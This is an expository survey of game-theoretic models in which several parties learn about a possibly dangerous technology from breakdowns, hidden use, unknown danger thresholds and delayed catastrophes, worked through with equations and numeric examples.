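[λp(1 − p)W′ − λp(s − W)] / r = λhp − s

Here W is a party's expected cost at belief *p*, and W′ is the rate at which it changes with *p*. The first term on the left is the gain from growing more confident as time passes without a breakdown. The second is the loss if a breakdown ends the hope of using the cheaper machine. With the example's numbers, and with W equal to the planner's cost at *p* = 1/3, the solution is

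W = 8 + (1 − p)[2 ln((1 − p)/p) − 10 − 2 ln 2]

In this example, which Keller and Rady plot, trials start at the belief where W reaches 2. Solving the equation numerically gives a belief of about 0.456. Below it, each party spends a fraction (2 − W)/(8*p* − 2) of its time on the risky machine. The table gives total use, where 1 means one party using the machine full-time.

| Belief that the machines are bad | One party alone | Two parties, symmetric equilibrium | Planner for two |
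|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 0.42 | 0 | 0.34 | 2 |
| 0.38 | 1 | 0.87 | 2 |
| 0.34 | 1 | 1.78 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

As long as nothing goes wrong, the parties move down this table. Each period without a breakdown makes the risky machine look safer and the next trial less of a sacrifice, so both parties use it more until they are using it full-time. In the breakthrough model, an uneventful period has the opposite effect, and the parties' effort declines. A dangerous technology that has not yet had its first accident should therefore spread at an increasing pace. That pace does not indicate whether the technology is safe, because good and bad machines produce the same history up to the first breakdown.

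Learning can be very slow at first. If no breakdown occurs, the belief falls from 0.45 to 0.333 in a quarter of a period under the planner, but in about 1.3 periods in the symmetric equilibrium. More than a third of that longer time passes before the belief reaches 0.44.

### Past the lone party's cutoff

In the table, two parties run some trials at 0.42 and 0.45, where a party on its own would run none. This is the encouragement effect. It doesn't arise when breakthroughs are conclusive, because a breakthrough leaves nothing more to learn. Here the parties hope for a period without breakdowns, which would make everyone somewhat more confident but wouldn't settle the question.

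The size of the effect can be found by comparing the extra cost of using the risky machine with the benefit at the cutoff. At a belief of 0.40, the extra cost to a lone party is 8 × 0.4 − 2 = 1.2. Using the machine lowers the belief by 0.24 per period, and since a lone party's expected cost is 5*p*, this is worth 5 × 0.24 = 1.2, so the party is indifferent. With a neighbour, a fall in the belief is worth more, because the neighbour does part of the experimenting from then on. In the symmetric equilibrium, expected cost falls by about 6.65 for each unit that the belief falls just below 0.456, so a party is willing to start there at an extra cost of 1.65.

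The planner would start even sooner. At a belief of 0.50, a trial lowers its user's payoff by 2 per period and improves each party's prospects by 1. The pair's combined gain offsets the loss, but a party deciding for itself would lose 2 to gain 1.

At a belief of 0.49, then, neither party uses the risky machines, so no evidence arrives to change their minds. Both keep paying 2 forever, even though there is a 51% chance that the machines are harmless and would cost nothing to run. The expected loss is small, since the planner's expected cost at this belief is 1.96.

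The loss can be much larger with more parties. The next table applies the same formulas to larger groups, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Number of parties | All use the risky machine below | Trials start below (symmetric equilibrium) | Planner starts below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.456 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.286 | 0.489 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.268 | 0.500 | 0.786 |
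| Very many | 0.250 | 0.512 | 1.000 |

Adding parties can raise the belief at which the planner would start trials almost to 1, but it barely changes the belief at which the parties start them in equilibrium. At a belief of 0.6, each of ten parties would have an expected cost of 1.53 if they followed the planner, compared with 2 in the symmetric equilibrium, where they run no trials. Adding parties also shrinks the range of beliefs in which free-riding does no harm towards the myopic cutoff. At a belief of 0.34, ten parties together run the equivalent of 1.6 full-time trials, slightly less than two parties would.

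*Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners* (2024) describes a similar saturation effect among consumers. In some environments, more opportunities to learn from others slow both adoption and learning, leaving consumers no better off and possibly worse off.

### The first volunteer can do better than the free-rider

The parties can also take turns, each using only one machine at any given belief. When two parties do this, exactly one of them runs trials at each belief between 0.333 and an upper limit.

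In the most unequal arrangement, party A starts. If the belief falls to 0.436 without a breakdown, party B takes over and A returns to the safe machine. At 0.333 A rejoins, and both use the risky machine from then on. B's expected cost while it runs trials, calculated backwards from 0.333, is 5*p* − (1 − *p*)²/(4*p*). This reaches 2 at 0.436, the most pessimistic belief at which B is willing to work alone. A's expected cost during its turn is 5*p* − 3(1 − *p*)²/(4*p*), which reaches 2 at about 0.483. Trials therefore start at a more pessimistic belief than in the symmetric equilibrium, but still below the planner's 0.50. At 0.49 there are again no trials.

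At a belief of 0.45, Party A's expected loss is about 1.75 and Party B's is 2.00, the same as if A did not exist. B does worse than A even though it watches while the machines look most dangerous and takes its turn when they look safer.

A's trials are worth nothing to B because B's expected cost is 2 whatever their result. If A has a breakdown, B stays with the safe machine, which costs 2. If A has none, the belief falls to 0.436, where B has to take over the trials and is only just willing to, so its expected cost is also 2. A, by contrast, gets a free ride just when the information has become useful to it. B's turn is also longer. If A starts at 0.483, its turn has about an 8% chance of ending in a breakdown, while B's turn, if it comes, has about a 15% chance.

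In the breakthrough example, the party that ran the trials at the most pessimistic beliefs did worse than its partner. Uneventful trials made the parties more pessimistic, so its turn came last and its partner never reciprocated. With breakdowns, the most pessimistic turn comes first, and the partner reciprocates afterwards if all goes well. This depends on B taking over, which it does in equilibrium because the belief would otherwise stay at 0.436 and B would gain nothing by waiting.

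Two parties can share the burden more evenly by swapping roles more often. This changes each party's cost but not their average cost, and trials still start at a belief of 0.483. With three or more parties, sharing the work more evenly allows trials to start at more pessimistic beliefs, though Keller and Rady show that the starting belief always stays some distance short of the planner's cutoff. Swapping roles infinitely often let the parties experiment at more pessimistic beliefs in the breakthrough model, but it would not do so here.

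The next table compares expected costs per party, averaged over the two parties where they take turns.

| Belief that the machines are bad | One party alone | Symmetric equilibrium | Taking turns | Planner for two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 1.960 |
| 0.45 | 2.000 | 1.958 | 1.873 | 1.800 |
| 0.42 | 2.000 | 1.770 | 1.750 | 1.680 |
| 0.38 | 1.900 | 1.548 | 1.571 | 1.520 |
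| 0.34 | 1.700 | 1.361 | 1.370 | 1.360 |
| 0.30 | 1.500 | 1.200 | 1.200 | 1.200 |

Taking turns is better on average above a belief of about 0.41, and the symmetric equilibrium is better between 0.333 and about 0.41. At the pessimistic end, one party using the risky machine full-time learns far more than two who hardly use it. Just above 0.333, two parties who split their time both still use the risky machine almost full-time, whereas if they take turns, one of them stops completely. With conclusive breakthroughs, Keller and colleagues found that taking turns gave a higher total payoff at every belief where parties in the symmetric equilibrium would split their time.

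All of these equilibria keep the Markov restriction. If Hörner and colleagues' conjecture about accidents is right, parties who can react to past behaviour could come close to the planner's solution, which in this example means starting at nearly 0.50.

### Turning down free information

In the symmetric equilibrium with breakdowns, free information can make the parties worse off, and they may prefer not to have it. This can't happen to someone who decides alone, since she can always ignore the information.

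Suppose the belief is 0.40, and an outside laboratory offers the parties a weak test result that will move the belief to 0.35 or 0.45 with equal probability. Without the test, each party expects to pay 1.655. With it, each expects to pay 1.404 after the encouraging result and 1.958 after the discouraging one, an average of 1.681. Both would be slightly better off if the laboratory kept the result to itself.

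The harm comes from how the result changes the other party's behaviour. Each party spends 75% of its time on the risky machine at a belief of 0.35, 29% at 0.40 and 3% at 0.45, so on average the test increases the number of trials. But in this range the value of a trial to each party equals its extra cost, so a trial is worth 0.8 at a belief of 0.35 and 1.6 at 0.45. The other party therefore runs most of its trials when they are worth least.

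Keller and Rady show that a signal can do harm whenever it keeps the belief within the range where the parties split their time. The planner would be indifferent to the same signal, because she would have all the parties use the risky machine whatever the result. In the symmetric equilibrium with conclusive breakthroughs, a small signal never does harm.

The result does not extend to accident records. Suppose the parties' belief is 0.40, and an outsider who has already run the risky machine for about a fifth of a period offers them the full record. There is an 8% chance that it contains a breakdown, which would show them that the machines are bad. Otherwise their belief falls to 0.35. The record lowers each party's expected cost from 1.65 to 1.45. Keller and Rady show that, in equilibrium, watching a risky machine in use never raises a party's expected cost, although it can leave the cost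 unchanged, as A's trials did for B.

A weak signal can also help parties who are not running trials. At a belief of 0.49, a test that moved the belief to 0.44 or 0.54 with equal probability would lower the average cost from 2 to about 1.95, because the encouraging result would lead them to start trials. A regulator that publishes an inconclusive safety study would therefore do good or harm depending on how worried the parties already were.

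### A corner in the cost curve

The planner's expected cost rises in a straight line from 0 to 2 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.50, then stays at 2, so its graph has a corner at 0.50. In most economic problems about when to stop, including the one with breakthroughs, the curve bends gradually and meets the flat part without a corner. Economists call this property smooth pasting and routinely use it to find cutoffs. It fails in the breakdown model, both at the planner's cutoff and at the belief where trials start in each of the equilibria above.

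The cost curve has a corner at the cutoff because a short trial at a belief just above the cutoff cannot change the planner's decision, so it is worthless. If the belief is 0.51 and the machine runs for a moment without a breakdown, the belief is still above 0.50 and the planner would still stop. If the machine breaks down, the planner has even more reason to stop. Just below 0.50, however, the planner runs the trial, so it must be worth its considerable extra cost. The value of a short trial therefore jumps from zero to a positive amount at the cutoff. Part of that value comes from growing confidence and depends on the slope of the cost curve, so the slope must jump too.

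With breakthroughs, a moment without news takes the belief past the cutoff, into the region where trials stop. The planner gives up just when the falling chance of success no longer justifies another trial, and nothing jumps. Keller and Rady point to a statistical problem, solved by Peskir and Shiryaev in 2000, that shows both cases. An observer counts random events and has to decide whether their rate is high or low. The estimated probability of a high rate drifts down between events and jumps up when one occurs. The curve is smooth at the lower stopping point, which the belief drifts into, and has a corner at the upper one, which it drifts away from.

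One can find the planner's cutoff without smooth pasting by requiring only that the expected cost not jump there. If two parties used a cutoff of 0.6, each would expect a cost of 2.4 just below it, while the safe machine costs 2. With a cutoff of 0.4, each would expect a cost of 1.6 at the cutoff and 2 just above it, so they would be stopping too early. The expected cost is the same on both sides of the cutoff only when the cutoff is 0.50.

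The differences between breakthroughs and breakdowns come from lopsided evidence, not from bad news alone. One kind of news arrives suddenly and the other builds up slowly while nothing happens, and the results depend on whether the slow kind is good or bad. Keller and Rady say that if costs instead arrived in a continuous noisy stream, like the payoffs in Bolton and Harris's model, the results would be exact mirror images of the earlier ones, with smooth pasting restored.

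### When a safe technology also fails

Few technologies are so safe that one accident proves them dangerous. Nickel–cadmium batteries fail too. In the second version of the model, a good machine also breaks down, at a rate λ₀ that is lower than the bad machine's rate λ₁. After a breakdown the belief jumps from *p* to

λ₁p / [λ₁p + λ₀(1 − p)]

Suppose a good machine breaks down a tenth as often as a bad one, so λ₀ = 0.1 and λ₁ = 1, and the other numbers are as before. Each breakdown makes the odds that the machines are bad ten times higher. After one breakdown, a belief of 0.30 rises to 0.81, but a belief of 0.03 rises only to 0.24, which may not be enough to make anyone stop.

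Whether to use the machine now depends on what the parties would do after a breakdown, and that depends on what they would do after the next one. The planner still uses a cutoff, but Keller and Rady find no formula for it. They do give a belief that it must exceed, which comes from supposing that all parties stop after the first breakdown:

(r + Nλ₁)(s − λ₀h) / [(rh + Ns)(λ₁ − λ₀)]

For two parties this is 0.333 in the example. The true cutoff is a little higher, because the planner can do better by continuing to use the risky machine after a breakdown if it had run for a long time without one. The planner's cutoff was 0.50 with conclusive breakdowns. It is lower here because a risky machine is less attractive to try if it costs something even when it is good.

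Most of the other results still hold. There is still one symmetric Markov equilibrium, where trials start between the lone party's cutoff and the planner's, and use grows as long as nothing goes wrong. The corner also remains. The parties may still refuse a weak free signal if breakdowns are informative enough, as they are with these numbers.

The encouragement effect therefore appears with both kinds of breakdown, as it did with the inconclusive breakthroughs in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (Keller and Rady, 2010).

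Equilibria in which the parties take turns are harder to analyse. With inconclusive breakthroughs, the parties can take unequal roles near the end of their trials and return to equal ones after any success, so the order of turns has no later effect. After a breakdown, parties who had become confident can return to beliefs at which their roles are unequal, so each party's expected payoff at the start depends on whose turn it would be after every possible breakdown. Keller and Rady say that such equilibria can be constructed numerically, but leave out the details.

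With false alarms, parties can abandon a good machine after trying it, which could not happen when breakdowns were conclusive. If two parties start at a belief of 0.333, the planner stops after a breakdown unless the belief has already fallen below about 0.05. That takes about 1.3 periods of full-time use by both parties without a breakdown. A good machine has more than a one-in-five chance of breaking down before then, in which case the planner abandons it permanently.

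## 2016 to 2017: accidents are public but use is hidden

In *Breakdowns*, every party can see how much the others use the risky machine, so they all learn the same thing from a period without accidents. Outside the model, accidents usually attract more attention than routine use. A hospital may hear that a new implant failed in another city without knowing how many patients have received it. The public hears only about the tax evaders who get caught.

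*Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2016) changes only one assumption of the breakdown model, so that no party can see whether the others are using the risky machine. Everyone still learns of each breakdown immediately, and a single breakdown still proves that the machines are bad. If a year passes without a breakdown, the machines may be good, or the others may not have tried them.

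In the two-party example from *Breakdowns*, the safe machine costs 2 per period, a breakdown costs 8, and the discount rate and the breakdown rate of a bad machine are both 1. Hiding use makes no difference at beliefs up to 0.333, because each party uses the risky machine full-time whatever the other does. When use is hidden, nobody uses the risky machine at beliefs of 0.40 and above, which is the cutoff for a lone party, whereas trials began at beliefs as high as 0.456 when the parties could see each other's use. The encouragement effect disappears because an uneventful trial cannot encourage a party that does not know about it.

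Between 0.333 and 0.40, the parties do run trials, but in an odd way. Suppose the starting belief is 0.38.

### Why no schedule holds

Suppose party A plans to start using the risky machine at once. Party B then does best to wait 0.20 periods. If nothing has gone wrong by then, A's trials will have brought B's belief down to 0.333, and B will start too.

But if B is going to start at 0.20, A no longer wants to go first. B cannot see whether A has started, so it will start at 0.20 even if A has done nothing. A can therefore stay with the safe machine, let B go first, and start at 0.41, which lowers A's expected cost from 1.65 to 1.59. B would then rather wait until 0.61, and so on. The postponements end when one party plans to start later than about 1.42. The other then prefers to start immediately rather than pay for the safe machine for so long, and the cycle begins again.

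Starting together isn't an equilibrium either. If both parties plan to start at once, each expects a cost of 1.52, but either could reduce its own to 1.49 by waiting 0.20 periods. Bonatti and Hörner prove that, for any number of parties and any starting belief in the range where trials are in doubt, no set of fixed plans is an equilibrium.

In the turn-taking equilibria of *Breakdowns*, A could not shirk this way, because B would have seen it and not taken over.

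### Why half-measures are never best

When use was visible, the parties resolved a similar conflict by splitting their time between the two machines. With hidden use, a party can always do better than by splitting its time.

Suppose a party plans to use the risky machine half-time for the next two months. It could instead use only the safe machine in the first month and only the risky one in the second. Total use is the same, but the expected losses come later, and the other party may have a breakdown first, which would make the second month's trials unnecessary. As long as the expected loss from a trial today exceeds its benefit, the party does better to delay the trial and then run it at full intensity. The same argument rules out any plan that mixes the two machines, so the party switches only once, using the safe machine until some date and the risky one from then on, unless there is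 a breakdown.

The argument fails when use is visible, because postponing a trial then also leads the other party to cut back its own trials. The other party sees that fewer trials have taken place, so it remains more worried.

A party's private experience also pushes it towards running either many trials or few. If it runs more trials than it planned without an accident, it becomes more confident and wants to run even more. Hörner and Skrzypacz point out that if it runs fewer than the others expect, it is left more pessimistic than they are and even less inclined to start.

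### The random start

Since neither a fixed starting date nor partial use works, each party chooses its starting date at random and keeps it secret. There is only one symmetric equilibrium of this kind. Bonatti and Hörner show that it is the only equilibrium when there are two parties, but they leave open whether asymmetric equilibria exist for larger groups.

Let *G*(*t*) be the probability that a party has not switched to the risky machine by time *t*, if there has been no breakdown. Let μ = *r*/λ, and let γ = (λ*h* − *s*)/*s*, which measures how much more a bad machine costs than the safe one. With time in units of 1/λ, and N parties, the distribution is

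G(t) = [(A − e^(μt)) / (A − 1)]^(1/(N−1)) × {1 − μ / [(N − 1)(A e^(−μt) − 1)]}

where

A = 1 / {1 − [γμ/(1 + μ)] × p₀/(1 − p₀)}

This applies until a final date, when every party that is still waiting switches:

T = (1/μ) ln{(N − 1) / [(N + μ − 1)(1 + μ − γμp₀/(1 − p₀))]}

In the example, γ is 3, μ is 1 and A is 12.4, so the first formula reduces to G(t) = (6.2 − e^t)/5.7 and the final date is 1.13. The probability that a party starts at once is about 9%, that it starts later but before the final date is 37%, and that it starts on the final date is 54%. If the other party behaves this way, every starting date from 0 to 1.13 has the same expected cost, 1.80, so neither party has a reason to prefer one date to another.

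Hiding use considerably delays the move to full-time use of the risky machine. If use were visible and nothing went wrong, both parties would be using it full-time after about 0.16 periods.

### How the parties come to disagree

The parties start with the same belief and see the same public record, but they draw different conclusions from it because each knows only about its own trials.

| Periods without a breakdown | Chance that a party has switched | Belief of a party still waiting | Belief of a party that started at once |
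|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.366 | 0.260 |
| 1.0 | 39% | 0.342 | 0.161 |
| 1.13 | 46%, then 100% | 0.333 | 0.139 |

Neither party is making a mistake, but they have different information. A party that started at once knows that at least one machine has been running the whole time, while a party still waiting knows only that the other might have been running one.

The lack of breakdowns also reassures a waiting party less than one might expect. After one period, the other party's plan gives a 61% chance that it has not yet switched. But if the machines are bad, a party that had switched would probably have had a breakdown by now, so the lack of breakdowns raises that chance to 72%.

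After 1.13 periods, each party knows that both are using the risky machine, but not how long the other has been using it. From then on, both think danger is less likely the longer they go without a breakdown, but they still disagree about how likely it is. If one party started immediately and the other at the end of the 1.13 periods, the odds the early starter assigns to danger stay at about a third of the late starter's until a breakdown ends the disagreement.

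The gap can be much wider than this. One of Bonatti and Hörner's graphs plots the distribution for three parties with a discount rate of 0.1, a starting belief of 0.5, and a bad machine that costs five times as much as the safe one. The last date for switching is 3.08. If nothing has gone wrong by then, a party that started at once puts the probability of danger at 1.7%, while one that waited until the end puts it at 27%.

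They expect the disagreement to be worse when good machines also fail occasionally, though they do not solve that case. An accident might then make the late starters stop while the early starters, who had become more confident, carried on.

As evidence, they cite studies of how unevenly new technologies spread, including one by Skinner and Staiger on the adoption of hybrid corn, tractors, computers and beta-blockers in different American states. This support is rather weak because the model explains why identical parties would start at different times, but states differ in many ways that affect whether a tractor is worth buying. Buyers of tractors and hybrid corn were also probably less worried about an accident than about whether the purchase would be profitable.

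### What hidden use costs

In the range where the parties randomize, each has an expected cost of *p*(*rh* + *s*) − *rs*/λ, or 10*p* − 2 in the example. The next table compares this with the costs from *Breakdowns*, using the symmetric equilibrium in both cases.

| Belief that the machines are bad | One party alone | Two parties, use hidden | Two parties, use visible | Planner for two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
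| 0.45 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 1.958 | 1.800 |
| 0.42 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 1.770 | 1.680 |
| 0.38 | 1.900 | 1.800 | 1.548 | 1.520 |
| 0.34 | 1.700 | 1.400 | 1.361 | 1.360 |
| 0.30 | 1.500 | 1.200 | 1.200 | 1.200 |

At a belief of 0.38, having a neighbour reduces a party's cost by 0.35 if use is visible, but by only 0.10 if it is hidden. Parties that took turns in view of each other would have an average cost of 1.57, which is also lower than that of parties with hidden use.

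Visible use helps because each party's trials then affect the other's behaviour. A party that starts early can expect its neighbour to see the uneventful trials and join in sooner, while one that holds back delays its neighbour too. This delay makes free-riding less attractive, even without deliberate punishment. When use is hidden, the neighbour starts on the date it has already chosen, whatever the party does.

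When use is hidden, the number of parties does not affect each party's expected cost. At a belief of 0.38, that cost is 1.80 with either two parties or ten, while a planner could reduce it to 0.97 with ten. Each additional party is another possible source of free information, so every party waits longer. The chance that anyone starts at once falls from 17% with two parties to 9% with ten, and the last date for switching moves from 1.13 to 1.72. When use is visible, parties do gain from being in a larger group, though less than they would under a planner.

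### A mediator who gives private advice

Some of this cost arises because the parties start at different times. If one starts at once and the other at time 1.13, their average cost is 1.77. If they instead tossed a coin to choose one of those dates and both started then, it would be 1.68. Two machines running together provide an answer sooner, and a party that starts late bears the cost of the safe machine while it waits.

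A coin that both could see would not work, however, because each would still prefer to start a little later than the other. Bonatti and Hörner instead consider a mediator who privately tells each party when to start, choosing dates that are slightly more likely to be close together than if the parties chose independently. They show that, for two parties, a small amount of this coordination always lowers expected costs and both parties are willing to follow the advice. The mediator needs no money or enforcement power, and Bonatti and Hörner suggest that trade associations or political representatives could play this role.

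They do not say how large the gain is, and they have not found the best possible scheme. But they show that the mediator should wait until a party's start date before telling it to start. A party that knew its date in advance would know more about the other's likely date, and so would be harder to persuade.

### When the news is good, hidden use is better

The benefit of making use visible depends on the news being bad. *Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) had already studied hidden effort when the news is good. A team works on a project that may be impossible. Each member bears the cost of her own effort, which nobody else can see, but everyone sees a success and shares equally in the benefit. Without a success, the team gradually loses hope and works less, though it never stops entirely. Larger teams take longer to succeed.

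The team would work less if its members could watch each other. Suppose a member takes a month off and everyone knows it. The lack of success that month is then weaker evidence against the project, so her colleagues stay more hopeful and make up for her absence by working harder later. If nobody knows about the month off, her colleagues become as discouraged as if she had worked, and she gains less from having taken it.

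With a dangerous technology, the same month off has the opposite effect on her colleagues. An uneventful month of trials would have reassured them, so if they know she ran none, they stay more worried and experiment less themselves.

In *Collaborating*, the members also share the reward from a success, but Bonatti and Hörner report that the ranking holds too in the exponential model of Keller and colleagues, where the parties affect each other only through information. If use is hidden in that model, then in the only symmetric equilibrium every party uses the risky arm full-time until the belief reaches the lone party's cutoff. The parties give up at the same belief as when use is visible, but without the long decline in effort beforehand. In the earlier example with ten parties and a belief of 0.6, each party's expected payoff is about 1.186 when use is hidden and 1.092 in the symmetric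 Markov equilibrium with visible use.

Better monitoring therefore does not always reduce free-riding. For teams like the one in *Collaborating*, Bonatti and Hörner recommend deadlines, which limit how long members can put off their work.

### Registers of use

The policy implication of the bad-news case is to publish how much people use a technology as well as how often it goes wrong. Bonatti and Hörner cite the US Food and Drug Administration's Unique Device Identification system, which tracks medical devices through their distribution and use, as a source of information about both outcomes and the extent of use. They also mention regulations that encourage oil companies to share what they put into their fracking wells. They say their results help explain such arrangements, but they do not test whether the arrangements changed behaviour.

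The argument applies to an implant only if the main doubt is about its safety. Doctors may also doubt whether it works, and a year in which it neither harms nor noticeably helps anyone would make them more confident that it is safe but less confident that it works. If the doubt about whether it works matters more, a register of use could slow trials down.

The model also assumes that everyone hears of every accident, even without a register of devices, and that one accident is conclusive. A real register may reveal accidents that would otherwise stay unknown. That benefit could easily be worth more than the information about use, but the model leaves it out.

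Even when these conditions hold, the gain from making use visible depends on how worried the parties are. In the example, each party gains 0.25 at a belief of 0.38 but only about 0.04 at 0.34 or 0.45. There is no gain below 0.333, where everyone uses the machine anyway, or above 0.456, where nobody does. The parties also have to see one another's use as it happens. A register that appeared several years late would omit the most recent trials, which matter most to their next decision.

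The table also includes only the users' costs. Bonatti and Hörner list tax evasion and financial fraud among their applications, since people who try them do not know how well the authorities can detect them. A public register of evaders who had not been caught would help other evaders, as the model describes. The argument for publishing use is an argument for more trials, so it applies only where more trials would benefit everyone affected.

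### Sharing the losses

A draft of the same paper from February 2016 contains another remedy, which works whether or not anyone can see who is using the technology. Bonatti and Hörner suppose that when one party has a breakdown, the others pay part of the loss. The right share is

α = [(λh − s)/(λh)] × (N − 1)/(N + r/λ)

In the two-party example this is a quarter, so a party that loses 8 in a breakdown receives 2 from its neighbour. Both parties then follow the planner's policy and use the risky machine full-time at any belief below 0.50.

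The numbers at 0.50 show why. Without insurance, using the risky machine costs its user an extra 2 per period on average, while the information is worth 1 to each party. With insurance, the user's extra cost falls to 1, which equals the information's value to it. The neighbour pays 1 per period on average and receives information worth 1, so it neither gains nor loses from the user's trials and has no reason to wait for them.

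An outside subsidy would be less effective. It can make the parties start sooner, but it does not solve the problem of coordinating their starting dates. If the parties also receive a little information from elsewhere, a subsidy shifts the whole range of starting dates earlier without narrowing it.

The insurance scheme requires everyone to know who had the accident, but not who used the machine without having one. It also requires the parties to cover exactly a quarter of each other's losses. They run too few trials if they cover less, and too many if they cover more, because each user then passes too much of the risk on to its neighbour. Either error is larger when use is hidden.

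## 2017 to 2020: danger thresholds and delayed catastrophes

In every model so far, a dangerous technology can cause an accident each time someone uses it, so a trial without an accident makes the next trial look safer. Other dangers involve thresholds or delays. A lake may absorb fertilizer for decades and then suddenly fill with algae when the runoff passes some limit, so years of safe use at one level are little help in judging whether a higher level is safe. An ice sheet may begin an irreversible collapse long before anyone notices, so the absence of harm today does not show that past actions were harmless.

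### A danger that starts at an unknown level

Suppose total use can be anything from 0 to 1, and a catastrophe happens as soon as use passes a fixed threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. If use has reached 0.4 and nothing has happened, the threshold must be higher than 0.4. Staying at 0.4 then carries no risk and adds no information, however long it lasts. Moving to 0.5 carries a 0.1/0.6, or about 17%, risk of catastrophe.

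The same step would carry a 10% risk from a starting point of 0 and a 50% risk from 0.8. Unlike a clean trial under a constant hazard, a successful expansion makes the next one more dangerous, because the threshold must lie in the smaller range that remains.

Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, studies a game with a danger threshold. His main example is a freshwater reservoir with several users. Rain refills it every year, but if total use in any year passes the threshold, saltwater seeps in and ruins it for good. Each user takes an equal share of the total that has already proved safe, and can take more at the risk of ruining the reservoir. If the reservoir survives, the higher total becomes the safe level, and all users share it equally from then on.

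Diekert shows that a single owner would experiment at most once. Going from 0.4 to 0.5 in two steps carries the same total risk as going in one, and only delays the extra water. Smaller steps don't limit the damage either, because any overshoot, however small, destroys the reservoir. An owner who chooses not to experiment this year learns nothing new, and so has no reason to choose differently next year.

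The users as a group also experiment at most once in what Diekert calls the cautious equilibrium, but they usually go too far. In his worked example, each user's yearly payoff is the square root of the water it uses, and next year's payoff counts for 80% of this year's. (He chose this heavy discounting to make the effects easy to see.) If *s* is the safe level, N users expand their total to

1/3 + N(1 − s)/12

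Users stay at *s* if the formula gives less than *s*, and use everything if it gives more than 1. A planner would follow the formula for N = 1 regardless of the number of users.

| | Stay put if the safe level is at least | New total, starting from 0.4 | Chance of ruining the reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.385 | 0.400 | 0 |
| Two users | 0.429 | 0.433 | 6% |
| Five users | 0.529 | 0.583 | 31% |
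| Ten users | 0.636 | 0.833 | 72% |

### When fear of the threshold is enough

If the safe level is above the figure in the first column, the users can stay there indefinitely without any agreement or punishment. Each user has too much to lose to risk the reservoir, provided that the others don't risk it either. The planner would also choose to stay at the safe level. With five users, the required level falls from 0.529 to 0.387 if next year's payoff counts for 95% of this year's, because patient users put more weight on keeping the reservoir.

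Knowing where the threshold is makes restraint much easier. Five users with the original discounting could hold their total exactly at any known threshold above about 0.17, including 0.4. If they know only that 0.4 is safe, they raise it to 0.583. Diekert contrasts his results with a one-shot model by Barrett, in which countries can usually agree to avoid a catastrophe if they know the threshold but not if they don't. In Diekert's repeated game, uncertainty makes restraint harder but does not rule it out.

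There is always a second equilibrium, in which everyone drains the reservoir at once, because a user who expects the others to do so has no reason to save any water. Diekert finds the cautious equilibrium fairly robust in a case with ten users. Over a wide range of safe levels, a user does better by being cautious even if there is a 50% chance that all the others will drain the reservoir.

Diekert acknowledges that few real resources have gone through one expansion followed by either collapse or permanent restraint. Limits on how fast use can grow would spread the experiment over several years. A sole owner may also expand gradually if a larger overshoot does more damage. In his example of this case, two users still expand in a single step unless they are almost perfectly patient, because neither counts the full damage from overshooting. He also considers only Markov strategies. If users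 could respond to past behaviour, they might agree on the planner's step and threaten to drain the reservoir if anyone took more.

### Who wants to go first

With a shared reservoir, users who let someone else run the experiment still bear its risk. Suppose five users are at a safe total of 0.4, each using 0.08, and one of them takes an extra 0.1. That user's expected payoff over all years rises from 1.41 to 1.48, because it has the extra water to itself in the first year. If the new total of 0.5 proves safe, the other four also gain, because all five then share the larger total. But the other four face the same 17% risk of losing everything, and their expected payoff falls to 1.34. Each user would therefore rather take the extra water than have another user take it.

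Diekert notes that the informational externality could in principle still lead to too little experimentation, but in his example the temptation to take water at the others' risk always outweighs this effect.

The result changes if each party bears only its own losses. Suppose two owners have separate reservoirs with the same unknown threshold, and both are at a safe level of 0.3. An owner who goes first would expand to about 0.39 and expect a payoff of 2.80. An owner who watches for a year and copies the expansion only if it succeeds can expect at least 3.01, so free-riding returns in its original form. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) cites a 2020 model by Chen in which firms face a common threshold but only the firm that crosses it bears the loss.

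### When the harm may already be on its way

In Diekert's main model, a year without a collapse proves that the year's use was safe, but this isn't true if the harm takes time to appear. Suppose a single trial had a 0.3 chance of setting off a catastrophe, which would then have a 0.2 chance of appearing in each period. After ten quiet periods, the probability that the trial set one off falls to about 0.044. This is the same as after ten clean trials in the earlier example with a constant hazard, but here the evidence comes from waiting rather than from more trials. If the chance of appearing in each period were 0.02, ten quiet periods would lower the probability only to 0.26.

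Liski and Salanié (2020) combine this delay with an unknown threshold. They compare it to skating on thin ice, where the first crack sets off the catastrophe but the ice breaks some time later, and the damage depends on how far the skater is from the shore when it breaks. In their model, though, nobody observes when the catastrophe is set off. Their term "legacy of the past" refers to the probability that past actions have already set off a catastrophe, given that none has yet appeared.

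The legacy of past experiments depends on when they took place as well as how far they went. The table again uses a threshold between 0 and 1, with current use at 0.4 and a 0.2 chance per period that a catastrophe already under way will appear.

| How use reached 0.4 | Legacy | Chance that moving to 0.5 sets off a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| In one jump, ten periods ago | 0.07 | 16% |
| In ten equal steps, one per period, the last just now | 0.23 | 13% |
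| In one jump, just now | 0.40 | 10% |

All three histories have the same level of use and no accidents, but after the recent jump there has been no time for any harm to appear. In the last column, the next step looks least dangerous when the overall situation is worst, because a step can set off a catastrophe only if earlier steps have not already done so.

### Press on or pull back

In Liski and Salanié's model, a planner controls a stock, such as carbon dioxide in the atmosphere or the number of people infected in a pandemic. Raising the stock brings benefits but may set off a catastrophe, and the planner never observes the trigger. She can lower the stock before the catastrophe appears, which may reduce the damage but does not cancel the catastrophe.

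Delay multiplies the weight the planner gives to the damage by *a*/(*a* + *r*), where *a* is the rate at which a triggered catastrophe appears and *r* is the discount rate. If *r* is 0.05, a catastrophe that takes five years to appear on average counts for 80% of an immediate one, and one that takes fifty years counts for 29%. Delay also creates the legacy, which can make the planner either bolder or more cautious.

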